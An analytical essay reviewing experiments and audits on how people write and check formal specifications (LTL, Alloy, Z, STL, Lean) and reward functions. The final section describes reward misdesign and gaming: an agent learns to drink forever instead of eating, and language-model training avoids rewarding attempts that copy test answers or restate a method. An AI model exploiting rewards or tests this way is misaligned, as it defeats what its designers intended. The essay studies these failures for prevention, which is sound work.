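| Outsiders in the team | All ideas: mean | All ideas: median | Feasible ideas: mean | Feasible ideas: median | Software engineering students per team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 23.5 | 12 | 5.05 | 1.75 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 16.5 | 16 | 4.60 | 3.50 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 18.3 | 17 | 4.20 | 3.50 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 31.9 | 31.5 | 6.35 | 4.50 | 2.9 |

In Niknafs and Berry's experiment, the mix of insiders and outsiders in a team had no significant effect on any type of idea, with p-values from 0.18 to 0.94. The data therefore don't establish their conclusion that adding an outsider with a computing background makes a team more effective. The mixed teams had higher medians than the all-insider teams on most measures but lower means on all of them, partly because one all-insider team produced an exceptional number of ideas. With ten teams of each type, the experiment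 could easily have missed a real effect in either direction.

The all-outsider teams had the highest medians for feasible ideas and for ideas overall. The argument that outsiders help by exposing insiders' assumptions doesn't predict this, because these teams had no insiders. Education is a more likely explanation. The all-outsider teams consisted almost entirely of software engineering students, while the all-insider teams had hardly any, and teams with more computing education produced significantly more feasible ideas. Niknafs and Berry tried to separate the effect of education statistically from that of the mix of insiders and outsiders, but the two overlapped too much for that to work well.

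*The Impact of Domain Knowledge on the Effectiveness of Requirements Engineering Activities*, Niknafs's doctoral thesis (2014), reports that an industrial case study supported the experiments. Aranda and colleagues describe the study as a single brainstorming group of four developers from a company and four people from a university. The insiders and outsiders had about the same number of ideas, but the outsiders had more new ones. It is hard to conclude much from eight people, and the client may not need the new ideas.

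None of these experiments properly tests whether outsiders ask about what insiders leave unsaid. The student teams had no client to question, and every team attended a half-hour lecture on mixed-direction text before starting, so the outsiders had already lost some of the ignorance that might have prompted useful questions. The clients in the Madrid interviews had memorised a written description of the system and answered every question as fully as they could, unlike specialists who have stopped noticing the obvious. A better test would use real specialists as clients, list the facts they consider too obvious to mention, and count how many of those facts each analyst uncovers.

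The argument for insiders is that they don't waste time on elementary questions and can recognise a misunderstanding. In an interview study of 58 final-year students that Aranda and colleagues discuss, those who knew the field asked more specific questions, while the others mostly asked general ones. But some of the knowledgeable students did poorly because they skipped questions whose answers seemed obvious. Both arguments are probably right about some questions, and a team of insiders and outsiders might cover more questions, but nobody seems to have shown this with real clients.

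### What knowledge of the field can prevent

A specification can be wrong because the author doesn't know what people want, or because the author knows but writes something else. Take the train again, and suppose that its engine must be off whenever the doors are open or staff are coupling carriages. An author who has never heard of the coupling rule might write

G(open → ¬engine)

This allows the engine to run during coupling. Another author knows both rules but leaves out the "always" and writes (with ∨ for "or")

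(open ∨ coupling) → ¬engine

This formula mentions everything that matters but applies only to the first moment of the run.

Knowing about railways could prevent the first error, just as knowing accounting helped Galletta's accountants find accounting errors. It can't prevent the second, because you can't learn from facts about trains that a formula needs an "always". The Madrid experiments measured only missing knowledge, since the students wrote their reports in ordinary language. Even in familiar fields, the reports left out almost half of the items on average. A longer series of interviews would presumably recover many of them.

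Knowledge of the field could still help people catch a misused operator if they see the behavior the formula allows. A railway engineer might miss the error when reading the formula, but wouldn't need to know any logic to object to a simulated train driving off with its doors open.

Writing a requirement in formal notation sometimes shows that nobody has decided what they want. An engineer might ask for the brake to stay on until the signal turns green. The formula "brake U green" also requires the signal to turn green at some point, which the train can't guarantee. A logician who knows nothing about railways would have to ask what should happen if the signal stays red, which the engineer may never have considered. This seems to me a better argument for an outsider with technical training than anything in the brainstorming data.

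## Experiments with people reading and writing formal logic

Someone who has decided what a train must do still has to express it as a formula, or check a colleague's formula. Researchers can test this skill separately from finding out what people want. They give participants a plain sentence and ask for a formula, or show them a formula and ask what it means, what follows from it or whether it is safe to use.

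### Three tasks in the same logic

Greenman and colleagues started their work on linear temporal logic (LTL) after two of them went to a talk about robot planning. The speaker, a roboticist, made a mistake while introducing the logic. The audience knew some LTL but didn't notice the mistake either.

They tested 57 students on a logic course in 2021, 29 researchers that summer and 11 students from the 2022 course. Of the researchers, 22 worked at least partly in formal methods, the field that develops specification languages and proofs about systems. Everyone did three tasks, with these shares of wrong answers:

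| Task | Students, 2021 | Students, 2022 | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge whether a given run satisfies a formula | 12% | 14% | 3% |
| Translate a formula into English | 23% | 24% | 15% |
| Translate an English sentence into a formula (authoring) | 47% | 47% | 28% |

The first row is the number of errors that Greenman and colleagues list divided by the number of answers. The formulas were short and described three lights on a panel or, in 2022, the engine, door and headlight of a locomotive.

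Every group did worst at writing formulas, the task that matters most for anyone who wants a machine to follow a specification. Even the researchers got more than a quarter of these formulas wrong, and real specifications are usually much longer.

### The missing "always"

Greenman and colleagues recorded errors with "always", the most common kind in every group, in 16% of the 2021 students' authoring answers, 18% of the 2022 students' and 12% of the researchers'. (These figures include some answers with an "always" that shouldn't be there, but omissions were more common.)

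In the earlier train example, the "always" was missing from the front of the formula. It can also go missing in the middle, where it is harder to see. One of the questions described a red light that is on for zero or more moments, then turns off and stays off. A correct formula is

Red U G(¬Red)

and without the "always" it becomes

Red U ¬Red

Now suppose the light does this:

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 and later |
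| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red light | on | on | off | on | off |

The light comes back on at moment 4, so this run should fail. It violates the correct formula because the light goes off for good only at moment 5 and is not on at every earlier moment. It satisfies the wrong formula because the light is on until moment 3 and off at moment 3.

The wrong formula is much weaker than the sentence it appears to translate. It accepts any run in which the light is off at least once, because there is then a first moment when the light is off, and it must have been on at every moment before that. The formula is therefore equivalent to F(¬Red).

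Four of the researchers' answers had a different problem. One question asked for a formula saying that the red light is on at exactly one moment, not necessarily the first. A researcher wrote

F(Red ∧ X(G(¬Red)))

This accepts a light that flashes ten times and then stays off, because "eventually" can refer to the last flash. The person seems to have assumed that it would pick out the first one. A correct formula has to rule out earlier flashes:

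¬Red U (Red ∧ X(G(¬Red)))

Twelve students in 2021 and three in 2022 made the same assumption about "eventually". Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper.

### How much better were the researchers?

For authoring, the comparison between the 2021 students and the researchers gives

error ratio = 47% ÷ 28% ≈ 1.7

This is close to the ratios of 1.8 and 2 from the spreadsheet experiments, but the researchers supplied only 58 authoring answers, two each, and about 16 were wrong. If all the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would be 1.1 to 2.6. But someone who gets one formula wrong is more likely to get another wrong. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between answers from the same person, the interval widens to about 1.0 to 2.8. The researchers probably had an advantage, but it could be anything from very small to almost threefold.

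The researchers were also asked clearer questions. In 2021, 18 student answers fitted a reasonable but unintended reading of the English, compared with one of the researchers' answers. If those answers were counted as wrong, removing them lowers the error rates to about 41% for students and 26% for researchers, and the ratio to 1.6. The 2022 students gave no such answers and still got 47% wrong, so ambiguous questions explain little of the gap.

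The notation also differed. The 2021 students used Electrum, a language that replaces the letters of LTL with English words and writes "after" for the "next" operator. "After Red" means that red is on at the next moment. Some students instead put "after" between two clauses, as in English, writing formulas like "Red after (not Red)". Electrum treated the space before "after" as "and", so it accepted the formula with a meaning the student hadn't intended. The researchers could use any LTL notation they liked, which probably protected them from this error.

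The 2022 course renamed the operator to "next_state". The new name did not reduce the students' overall error rate, although a moderate improvement would be hard to detect with 11 people. The board of Alloy, the modelling language that Electrum extends, also agreed to make the misuse a syntax error, which is a good fix because it works for both novices and experts.

Greenman and colleagues encouraged the students to check the syntax of their formulas before submitting them but didn't ask the researchers to do so, so at least one difference worked against the researchers. Neither group was supposed to use the tools that show what a formula allows, so the error rates apply to first drafts written without help.

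In the more recent *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed three groups who already knew linear temporal logic (LTL) about a version of it for runs that end. Even the experts made several mistakes.

### Knowing the operators is not enough

Gaps in the researchers' knowledge of LTL probably don't explain most of their authoring errors. When they judged whether a run satisfied a formula, they made only four errors in 116 answers. These were yes-or-no questions, so some of their correct answers must have been lucky. If people guess when they don't know, four wrong guesses suggest about four right ones, so the researchers didn't know the answer roughly 7% of the time. That is still far below their 28% error rate in authoring.

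The two tasks did not use matching formulas, so the comparison is rough. There is still good reason to expect a gap, because someone judging a run has to consider only that run, while someone writing a formula has to exclude every run that breaks the requirement, including ones they haven't thought of. The researcher who wrote the formula about a single flash would probably have noticed the problem if shown a drawing of a light flashing twice and asked whether the formula allowed it.

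The students had more basic trouble. About half of those tested in 2021, and nine of the 11 in 2022, showed signs of wrongly believing that "x until y" can be satisfied even if y never happens. Only two researchers did. People also confuse whether x has to stop being true when y becomes true (it doesn't). *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) uses this question to introduce the problem of misreading LTL. Experience seems to remove most errors about what an operator means, but a smaller share of errors in combining operators into a formula.

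### Repairing and building models in Alloy

Alloy specifications describe objects and the relations between them, and a program called the Alloy Analyzer generates examples that satisfy a specification or break a claimed property. In *An Empirical Study Assessing Software Modeling in Alloy* (2023), Mansoor, Bagheri and colleagues gave 17 novices and 13 more experienced people three Alloy models containing ten errors in total, with an English description of what each model should do. Participants earned a point for each error they fixed and half a point for changing the right line without fixing the error.

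The novices scored 5.6 out of 10 on average and the experienced group 8.6, so the novices lost about 3.2 times as many points. This difference is larger than in most of the spreadsheet and programming experiments and is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The experienced group included people with less than a year of Alloy if they rated their understanding of its syntax at least 3 out of 5. Using self-ratings to form the groups could exaggerate the effect of experience, because people who find Alloy easy will rate themselves higher. Mansoor and colleagues also acknowledge that some experienced participants might have already seen the models, which are common teaching examples.

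Writing a model was much harder. Eight people from each group received a partly written model of a linked list, a chain of items in which each one points to the next, and had to complete eight parts of it. Across all eight parts, the novices lost 74% of the points and the experienced people 34%, a ratio of 2.2. The hardest parts described how the list changes when someone adds or removes an item:

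| Part of the model | Novices correct | Experienced people correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding an item | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Removing an item | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| An example of a valid list | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

None of the 16 people got all eight parts right. Linked lists are among the first things computer science students learn, so a lack of domain knowledge can't explain much of this. Fatigue might, because experienced participants had already spent an average of 49 minutes on the repairs, and novices 81 minutes. Mansoor and colleagues also stopped sending out the task after complaints that it took too long.

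*Right or Wrong* (2024) studied how novices write Alloy. When they used only Alloy's logic of relations, 37% of their submissions were correct. Fewer were correct when they used temporal operators or quantifiers (words like "all" and "some"), and the wrong properties were then often too permissive, allowing behaviour they should have excluded. The red-light formula with the missing "always" is also too permissive.

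### Drawing conclusions from a specification

In the 1990s, a group at the University of Hertfordshire studied people trained in Z, a specification language based on logic and sets. *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, by Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, describes four experiments with 120 people, most of them university staff. The participants had used Z for an average of 4.6 years, and 110 had studied at least one system of logic. They had to decide what follows from a specification, as reviewers routinely do, rather than write one.

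One question concerned a nuclear reactor. The specification contained the rule

coolertemp > Maxtemp → ¬(reactor_status = Ok)

and the question stated that the status was not "Ok" after the check. Participants had to choose what they could conclude about the temperature beforehand. Many people would answer that it was above the maximum, but nothing follows. The rule says that overheating makes the status abnormal and leaves open whether other faults do too. Logicians call this error affirming the consequent.

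Forty people took part in the experiment on rules of this "if … then" form. They were right 98% of the time when a rule's condition was true and they only had to draw the stated conclusion. For questions like the one about the reactor, the average was about 73%. (The published list of averages seems to swap this figure with the 85% for another fallacy, since the discussion and the statistical model both make affirming the consequent the harder of the two.)

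Half the participants got realistic specifications, such as the reactor, and half got abstract ones about colours and shapes. The researchers also asked people to rate themselves as novice, proficient or expert, and fitted a model that predicts the chance of a correct answer. For affirming the consequent, it gives these error rates:

| Self-rated expertise in Z | Realistic specification | Abstract specification |
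| --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | 35% | 57% |
| Proficient | 9% | 19% |
| Expert | 9% | 18% |

Novices' error rate was about 4 times that of experts on realistic specifications and 3 times on abstract ones. Proficient users and experts had almost exactly the same error rate. The estimate for proficient users is imprecise, so the experiment may have missed a real advantage for experts, but the result fits the pattern among programmers, where much of the improvement seems to come early. Even the experts got nearly one in five of the abstract questions wrong, though these involved rules with only a single "if". Vinter and colleagues set no time limit and said nothing to encourage participants to rush.

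The number of correct answers correlated at 0.41 with years of using Z and at 0.45 with self-rated expertise. With 40 people, the true correlation for years is probably between about 0.1 and 0.6. This is some of the best evidence that experience with formal notation helps. Self-ratings also predicted accuracy much better here than in most of the spreadsheet experiments, perhaps because people who work with Z can tell whether they struggle to read it.

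Realistic names helped in this experiment, but on many tasks in the other three, people did better with abstract material. Knowledge of reactors can help a reader reject a silly conclusion, but it can also make an invalid one seem obvious. The group's first experiment, *Reasoning about formal software specifications* (1996), had already suggested that many errors people make with logic in ordinary language also occur in formal specifications. *Quantified reasoning in formal specification* (1997) found the same for "all" and "some" among computer scientists trained in Z.

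The errors were also systematic. In a small pilot study, every participant made the same error when translating one piece of Z into English. Vinter and colleagues point out that a team could overlook such an error in a review. If five experts each have a 10% chance of missing an error and their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If they all reason the same way, the chance stays at 10%. In his doctoral thesis, *Evaluating formal specifications*, Vinter (1998) suggests rewriting specifications to avoid the forms that most often mislead readers, which could help people at every level of expertise.

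Having to use a formal notation can also make the solution worse. Roast and Siddiqi (1999) reached this conclusion from a study in which participants completed a partly written Z specification. People who have to concentrate on the notation presumably have less attention left for the problem.

### Deciding whether a specification is safe

In Vinter's experiments, people had to work out what a specification implied. Validation, such as a safety engineer approving a robot's instructions, is harder because everything the specification permits must be acceptable. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested validation with 62 people recruited from the general public and from formal methods research groups.

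Participants saw a grid on which a blue team played capture the flag, along with an STL specification for the blue team's movements. To win, blue had to reach the flag and bring it home without running into red players, who never moved. Each participant judged 30 specifications and chose one of three answers:

- valid, because every plan that satisfies the specification wins
- invalid, because no plan can satisfy it
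- invalid, because some plan satisfies it and still loses

The average score was 45%, or 13.6 out of 30. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

That comparison is slightly unfair to the participants, who didn't know the proportion and were trying to find the bad specifications. But they weren't good at it. They judged most of the valid specifications correctly but misjudged most of the ones that allowed blue to lose, by a large margin in both cases.

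A simplified example, without STL's time intervals, shows how this can happen. Suppose that the specification is

F(flag) ∧ F(home)

You can easily think of a winning plan that satisfies it, in which blue takes the flag and then goes home. But if blue starts at home, the second half is already true at the first moment, so blue can walk to the flag and stay there. The specification should be

F(flag ∧ F(home))

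Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. They also mention an older psychological finding that people take longer to process negative information than positive, and may avoid the effort. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

Siu and colleagues found a similar bias when they reanalysed the answers that Greenman's participants gave about individual runs. People were worse at recognising runs that violated a formula than runs that satisfied it. This is weaker evidence of a general preference for saying yes than it seems, because 38 of the 78 student errors on that task came from the belief that "x until y" doesn't require y, which by itself makes people accept runs they should reject.

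People more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.279. At that value, familiarity accounts for about 8% of the variation in people's ranks, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.5. One might have expected a much stronger relationship, because the sample included people who had never seen a logical formula. Siu and colleagues had also lowered the familiarity ratings of some people whose comments showed that they had misunderstood the question, for example by equating everyday arithmetic with formal logic.

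The 13 people who rated themselves as familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right. The familiar group was small enough that the experiment could have missed a modest difference there too. Still, neither group's confidence would have helped a manager much in deciding which specifications needed a second look. The two groups also showed no statistically significant difference in how often they gave each answer, so the study provides no sign that familiarity makes people much more suspicious.

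These participants were arguably not experts at the task. People in formal methods mostly write specifications and let software do the checking, and few of them spend their days validating formulas by eye. Siu and colleagues accept this and suggest that training in auditing or quality assurance might help more. They also cite Vinter's research as evidence that years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy best. In the experiment on "if … then" rules, self-rated expertise predicted it slightly better than years did, but the difference between 0.45 and 0.41 is negligible with 40 people, and the thesis they cite also covers other experiments. Either way, Vinter's results are a good reason not to read the low correlation in the capture-the-flag experiment as proof that experience is useless. Vinter's Z users answered questions close to their normal work, while everyone in the capture-the-flag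 experiment was new to the game.

Neither writing out the symbols in English nor presenting the specification as a decision tree significantly improved accuracy, although participants preferred the English version. This suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main problem. The specifications contained between 17 and 49 symbols, which is short for a useful robot's specification, and within that range participants did not score significantly lower on longer ones.

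Siu and colleagues also looked for research supporting the common claim that people can easily interpret temporal logic. They found 25 relevant papers from 2012 to 2022, and none had tested the claim by asking anyone but the authors to interpret the resulting specifications.

The bias towards accepting specifications is especially worrying because authors and reviewers are likely to err in the same direction. When people leave out an "always", the formula usually permits too much, and the specifications that participants in the capture-the-flag experiment most often approved by mistake were also too permissive. Reviewers would probably do better if they asked how a machine could satisfy the specification and still do the wrong thing, rather than looking for a good outcome, but Siu and colleagues didn't test that instruction.

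### Help from software

Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?*, studied 16 computer science students in Luxembourg who had just spent seven weeks learning the B-method. In the B-method, a specification describes a system's possible states, the operations that change them and the properties that must stay true throughout. Each student wrote one specification without an AI assistant and then another, for a different problem, with ChatGPT. Two instructors graded them:

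| Year | Students | Average without ChatGPT | Average with ChatGPT | Free version of ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 6 | 78% | 60% | GPT-3.5 |
| 2024 | 10 | 73% | 71% | GPT-4 |

ChatGPT didn't improve the students' specifications, but it may not have caused the drop in 2023. No group wrote the second specification unaided, so the drop could have come from a harder problem. The first specification also counted for 30% of the course mark, which gave students a strong reason to take it seriously. Students who relied less on ChatGPT wrote better specifications, but good students may have needed it less. Both models are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

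Tools that show the consequences of a formula address the problem more directly. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes how a team with backgrounds in logic wrote STL formulas for dangerous traffic situations with the help of a program called STL Debugger. The user writes a formula, looks at examples of what it means, and revises it if they differ from what was intended. The team had expected the program to help beginners but found that they needed it too, and used it to correct their own trial formulas. They don't report how many drafts were wrong, so no error rate can be calculated.

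An example helps only if the user asks for it and recognises what is wrong. All of Mansoor's participants had the Alloy Analyzer, and novices who used it more while repairing models tended to score higher. But when writing the rule for adding an item to a linked list, only two participants, one novice and one experienced user, are known to have run the rule to see what it produced. Neither ended up with a correct rule, even though the analyzer had displayed a plainly wrong list.

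## Errors found in specifications and reward functions that experts wrote

Participants in laboratory tests of logic work on short formulas, with little time and not much at stake, while specialists on a real project have months, colleagues and tools. Audits and case reports can show that these specialists still make errors, and often how the errors came about. They can't show whether novices would have made more, because no group of novices writes the same specification for comparison. They also rarely give an error rate, because auditors count errors but usually not the requirements or formulas that could have been wrong. The count also leaves out errors that nobody has noticed.

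### Spacecraft software

In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) examined software errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She classified 87 of Voyager's errors and 122 of Galileo's as safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. She traced errors from the fault in the program to the human error that caused it, and then to the weakness in the project that made the human error more likely.

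About half of the safety-related faults (52% for Voyager, 47% for Galileo) were in existing functions that didn't do what the requirements called for. In other cases the software lacked a necessary operation, often a check that incoming data were reasonable. A third group consisted almost entirely of wrong values in conditions or limits, like the spreadsheet warning set at 7,000 instead of 70,000. Of all faults of this third type, 73% were safety-related.

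The main cause of these faults was that developers had not recognised or understood a requirement. In nearly half of the safety-related errors with this cause, the requirement was missing altogether. Faults in the connections between components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers, and seldom from poor communication within a team. The software developers often lacked full information about how the hardware behaved, which more programming skill wouldn't have given them.

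These percentages describe errors that remained until late in the project, after the engineers had presumably corrected many others. If they were like Allwood's students, who caught most of their miscalculations but none of their skipped steps, missing requirements would make up a larger share of the late errors than of all the errors the engineers made.

Some missing requirements may also have been impossible to write down at the start. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) argue that developers of complex embedded systems, such as spacecraft, continue to discover requirements after deployment. Calling these omissions expert errors seems a little harsh, although the machine will still follow the incomplete specification.

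### Bugs in formally verified systems

Programs that specialists have proved correct provide a better test of expert specifications. If the proof is sound, any remaining problem must come from something the proof didn't cover. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for such problems in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers, which have to give consistent answers even when the network misbehaves or, in two of the systems, when a server crashes.

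Fonseca and colleagues read the source code, specifications and documentation, and formed hypotheses about what might be wrong. They tested these with a program that duplicated and reordered network messages and made disk operations fail. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they checked the other two for it. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Bugs |
| --- | --- |
| Specifications | 2 |
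| Verification tools | 3 |
| Code connecting the proved program to the network and disk | 11 |
| The proved protocols | 0 |

The researchers spent more than eight months on the project and searched specifically for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, but found none. Four mature systems without correctness proofs had 12 protocol bugs in a sample of one year's bug reports. These systems were much larger and had many more users, so the totals aren't comparable, but finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems is still impressive.

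The 11 bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions. Chapar, for example, used an algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. This is a basic fact about UDP, so the developers probably knew it but failed to connect it with the algorithm's assumption.

One of the 11 also shows why "no bugs in the proved code" needs qualifying. A Verdi server could crash while running a function generated from verified code, because the function ran out of memory when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof was valid but didn't cover memory use.

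The first specification bug was in IronFleet, whose specification didn't require the server to discard duplicate requests. For example, if a counter stands at 5 and the network delivers a client's request to add 1 twice, the counter should read 6. IronFleet's program did discard duplicates, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off this protection, the program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed the counter to reach any value after a single operation.

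IronFleet's developers agreed that the guarantee was missing but disputed that this was a bug. They said they had known about it, that their definition of consistency didn't include it, and that the application running on the servers could remove duplicates itself. Whether experts made one or two specification errors here therefore depends on what they intended. Fonseca and colleagues reasonably argue that users would generally expect the guarantee and could build a faulty application if they relied on it.

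Nobody disputed the second one. A test program for Chapar was supposed to check that anyone who could see a post announcing a photo could also see the photo. In simplified form, it went like this:

```
if post is "Uploaded":
    read photo
    if post is empty: report a fault
```

The last line should have checked whether the photo was empty. As written, it could never report a fault, because the program only reaches it when the post contains the word "Uploaded". This looks like a slip, similar to clicking the wrong cell in a spreadsheet. The author clearly knew what to test, since the correct test differs by one word.

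Two errors in three systems are not enough to estimate an error rate, and the people who found them were looking for errors. Neither error made the existing servers return wrong answers, but both meant that the proofs guaranteed less than they appeared to, since a future version with a real fault could have passed.

### Logicians describing dangerous driving

ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated vehicles, includes 24 dangerous traffic situations on motorways. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* describes two of the errors its authors made while translating these situations into STL. They used STL Debugger to correct their drafts.

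In the first, the formulas lacked a condition that the cars start at a safe distance. To see why this matters, take a simplified formula for a car that endangers you by driving too slowly in front of you:

slower U danger

Here "slower" means that the other car is driving more slowly than yours. Suppose a recording begins with the two cars already too close, and the other car is in front and driving faster. The formula is still true, even though the other car isn't slower. "x until y" requires x only at the moments before y, and if there is danger at the first moment, there are no earlier ones.

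Judging by the team's data, this would have come up often. In drone recordings of German motorways, 99,656 pairs of cars were dangerously close at some point, but only 32,398 of those pairs had first been safe for long enough. Up to two-thirds of the dangerous pairs could therefore have triggered the problem, though not every formula would have been true for all of them.

The second error was a definition of danger that was too loose. STL Debugger generated an example that met the definition even though the cars were too far apart to affect each other. The team replaced the definition with a rule based on whether the rear car could brake comfortably in time if the front car braked as hard as possible.

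Both drafts were too permissive, as were most of the formulas that were missing an "always". The team is unlikely to have made these errors out of ignorance of the logic, because it explains in its own paper that an "until" formula is trivially true when its second part is true at the start.

The finished paper also seems to contain an error. It gives a car's speed along the road as v sin θ, where v is the car's speed and θ is its orientation relative to a line along the road. For a car driving straight ahead, θ is zero, so the formula gives a speed of zero. The sine and cosine appear to be swapped, unless the team measured the angle from a line across the road. The error is probably only in the write-up, since the results would otherwise look very strange.

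The evaluation can't show whether the new definition of danger is right. The team reports that 100% of the recordings its formulas picked out were true cases, but it defined a true case with a formula that is built into all the others. An error in the definition of danger would therefore affect both sides of the comparison.

In the evaluation, a literal reading of the ISO standard's descriptions covered only 74% of the recordings in which danger arose. After the team relaxed the definitions of accelerating, decelerating and being ahead, the descriptions covered 96%. The people who drafted the standard knew a lot about traffic, but either their descriptions were too narrow or their wording didn't convey what they meant.

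### Theorems proved about the wrong statement

A similar problem can affect a computer-checked proof. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 3,037 programming puzzles with specifications in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Each specification has a precondition, which defines the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which defines a correct output. The postcondition has two versions, a mathematical statement and a checker that a computer can run on test cases. A theorem establishes that the two agree for every allowed input.

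Suppose a puzzle asks for the position of the first 7 in a list, but the formal statement requires only that there be a 7 at the given position, and the checker tests only that. The theorem that the checker agrees with the statement is true, and a computer will accept its proof, but both would wrongly accept the position of the last 7 in a list with several.

An AI model, Kimi-K3, rather than an expert, wrote and repaired these specifications, and other models planned the work and judged the results. The human expert was one of the paper's authors, who had experience with Lean and compared 300 of the specifications with the original puzzles without help from any model. The review is therefore evidence of how well an expert checks specifications, not of how well experts write them.

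The 300 problems had 14 known specification errors. The reviewer alone found nine, and in all nine cases someone had already proved the misstated theorem. Three more were found both by the reviewer and through attempts at proof. The reviewer missed the last two, which were discovered only when a proof failed.

One of the missed errors had this form, where ∀ means "for all" and ↔ means "exactly when":

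∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B

It looks like "for every i below n, A is true exactly when B is". Lean groups the symbols differently:

∀ i, (i < n → A) ↔ B

When i is not below n, the part in brackets is automatically true, so B must be true too, even though the author meant to require nothing for those values. The specification therefore rejected every possible output. Wang and colleagues note that the text reads correctly, which is presumably why somebody who knew Lean approved it.

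The reviewer found 12 of the 14 known errors (86%), but that overstates the detection rate, since nine of them are known only because the reviewer found them. Proofs exposed the other five, and the reviewer found three of those, which gives a fairer estimate of 60%. This happens to match Panko's average for people checking spreadsheets, but an estimate based on five errors is hardly more than a guess. If the reviewer also caught 60% of the errors that proofs can't expose, there would have been 15 such errors, and six would still be in the 300 problems.

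Nobody has reviewed the other 2,737 problems in the same way. If the reviewed ones are typical, roughly 80 of the rest have a specification error that only a reader would notice, though chance alone could plausibly put the number anywhere from about 40 to 150.

### Reward functions

A reward function is the rule that gives a learning agent its numerical score, usually at every step. Designers more often choose the numbers by hand than compute them from a logical formula. A common reason is that an agent scored 1 for success and 0 for everything else has nothing to learn from until it first succeeds by luck. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, and these can change what the agent learns to do.

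Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined reward functions that researchers had published in leading venues. They applied eight simple checks and found flaws in nearly all of them. One check is whether the reward implies a sensible attitude to risk. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a car gets 10 points for completing a trip, loses 100 for a crash and gets 0 for staying parked. A penalty ten times the size of the reward may look cautious. But if p is the chance of a crash, driving beats staying parked whenever

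10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p > 0

which is true for any p below 1 in 11. The designer has told the car that it is worth setting out even if it will crash on one trip in twelve.

Experts wrote these reward functions, and other experts reviewed the papers. But researchers often write a reward to compare learning methods in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt, and they might take more care with a real car. The published reward functions may therefore be worse than the best that experts can write.

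In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched experts design a reward for an agent in a small grid with food in one place and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it should spend as little time hungry as possible. The experts typically judged how good each situation was on its own and set the reward to match. This often goes wrong because the agent maximises its total reward over time.

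Here is a simplified example, again with invented numbers:

| Situation | Reward per step |
| --- | --- |
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | +0.5 |
| Not hungry | +1 |

The order is sensible, since each situation is better than the one above it. Suppose that the food and water are six steps apart and that the agent can eat for ten steps before it gets thirsty. One round trip then earns

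10 × 1 (eating) − 6 × 1 (walking to the water) + 6 × 0.5 (walking back) = 7

over 22 steps, or about 0.32 per step. An agent that stays beside the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 per step. It will learn to do that, and never eat. With any value below 0.25 for "hungry but not thirsty", the round trip would have paid better. You can't see that threshold by looking at the three situations, however well you understand hunger and thirst. You have to work out what the agent could do with the numbers.

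Booth and colleagues also found that experts fitted their rewards too closely to the learning algorithm they were using. They adjusted the numbers until that algorithm did well, but the same reward could then work badly with another algorithm. Trial and error can therefore make a designer wrongly confident in a reward. The study observed only experts, so it doesn't show whether beginners would have done worse.

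More recent designers know about these problems and guard against some of them. Wang and colleagues used their specifications to train two AI models to write new ones, with a reward that depended on the first check an attempt failed:

| First check failed | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Format | 0 |
| Compiling | 0.1 |
| Running the tests | 0.2 |
| Using the tests it was given | 0.1 |
| Stating the problem instead of restating a method of solving it | 0.1 |
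| Overall quality | 0.4 |
| None | 1 |

Wang and colleagues deliberately set a low value for restating a method, so an attempt can get further and still receive less reward. The training compares several attempts at the same puzzle and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When they replayed the training data with a value of 0.3, attempts that restated a method scored above average in groups where nothing passed every check. Such groups made up 37% of the specification groups for the larger model and 47% for the smaller one. Simply rewarding attempts more for getting further would have taught the models to write the wrong kind of specification. Wang and colleagues also gave no reward to attempts that copied the test answers into a program.

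Training raised the larger model's share of specifications accepted at the first attempt from 19% to 66%, higher than that of any leading general-purpose model the researchers tested. Two of the researchers then checked 100 accepted specifications from the two trained models and found errors in 10. In all 10, the error was in the precondition, which allowed inputs that the puzzle had ruled out, for example because a limit on their size was missing.

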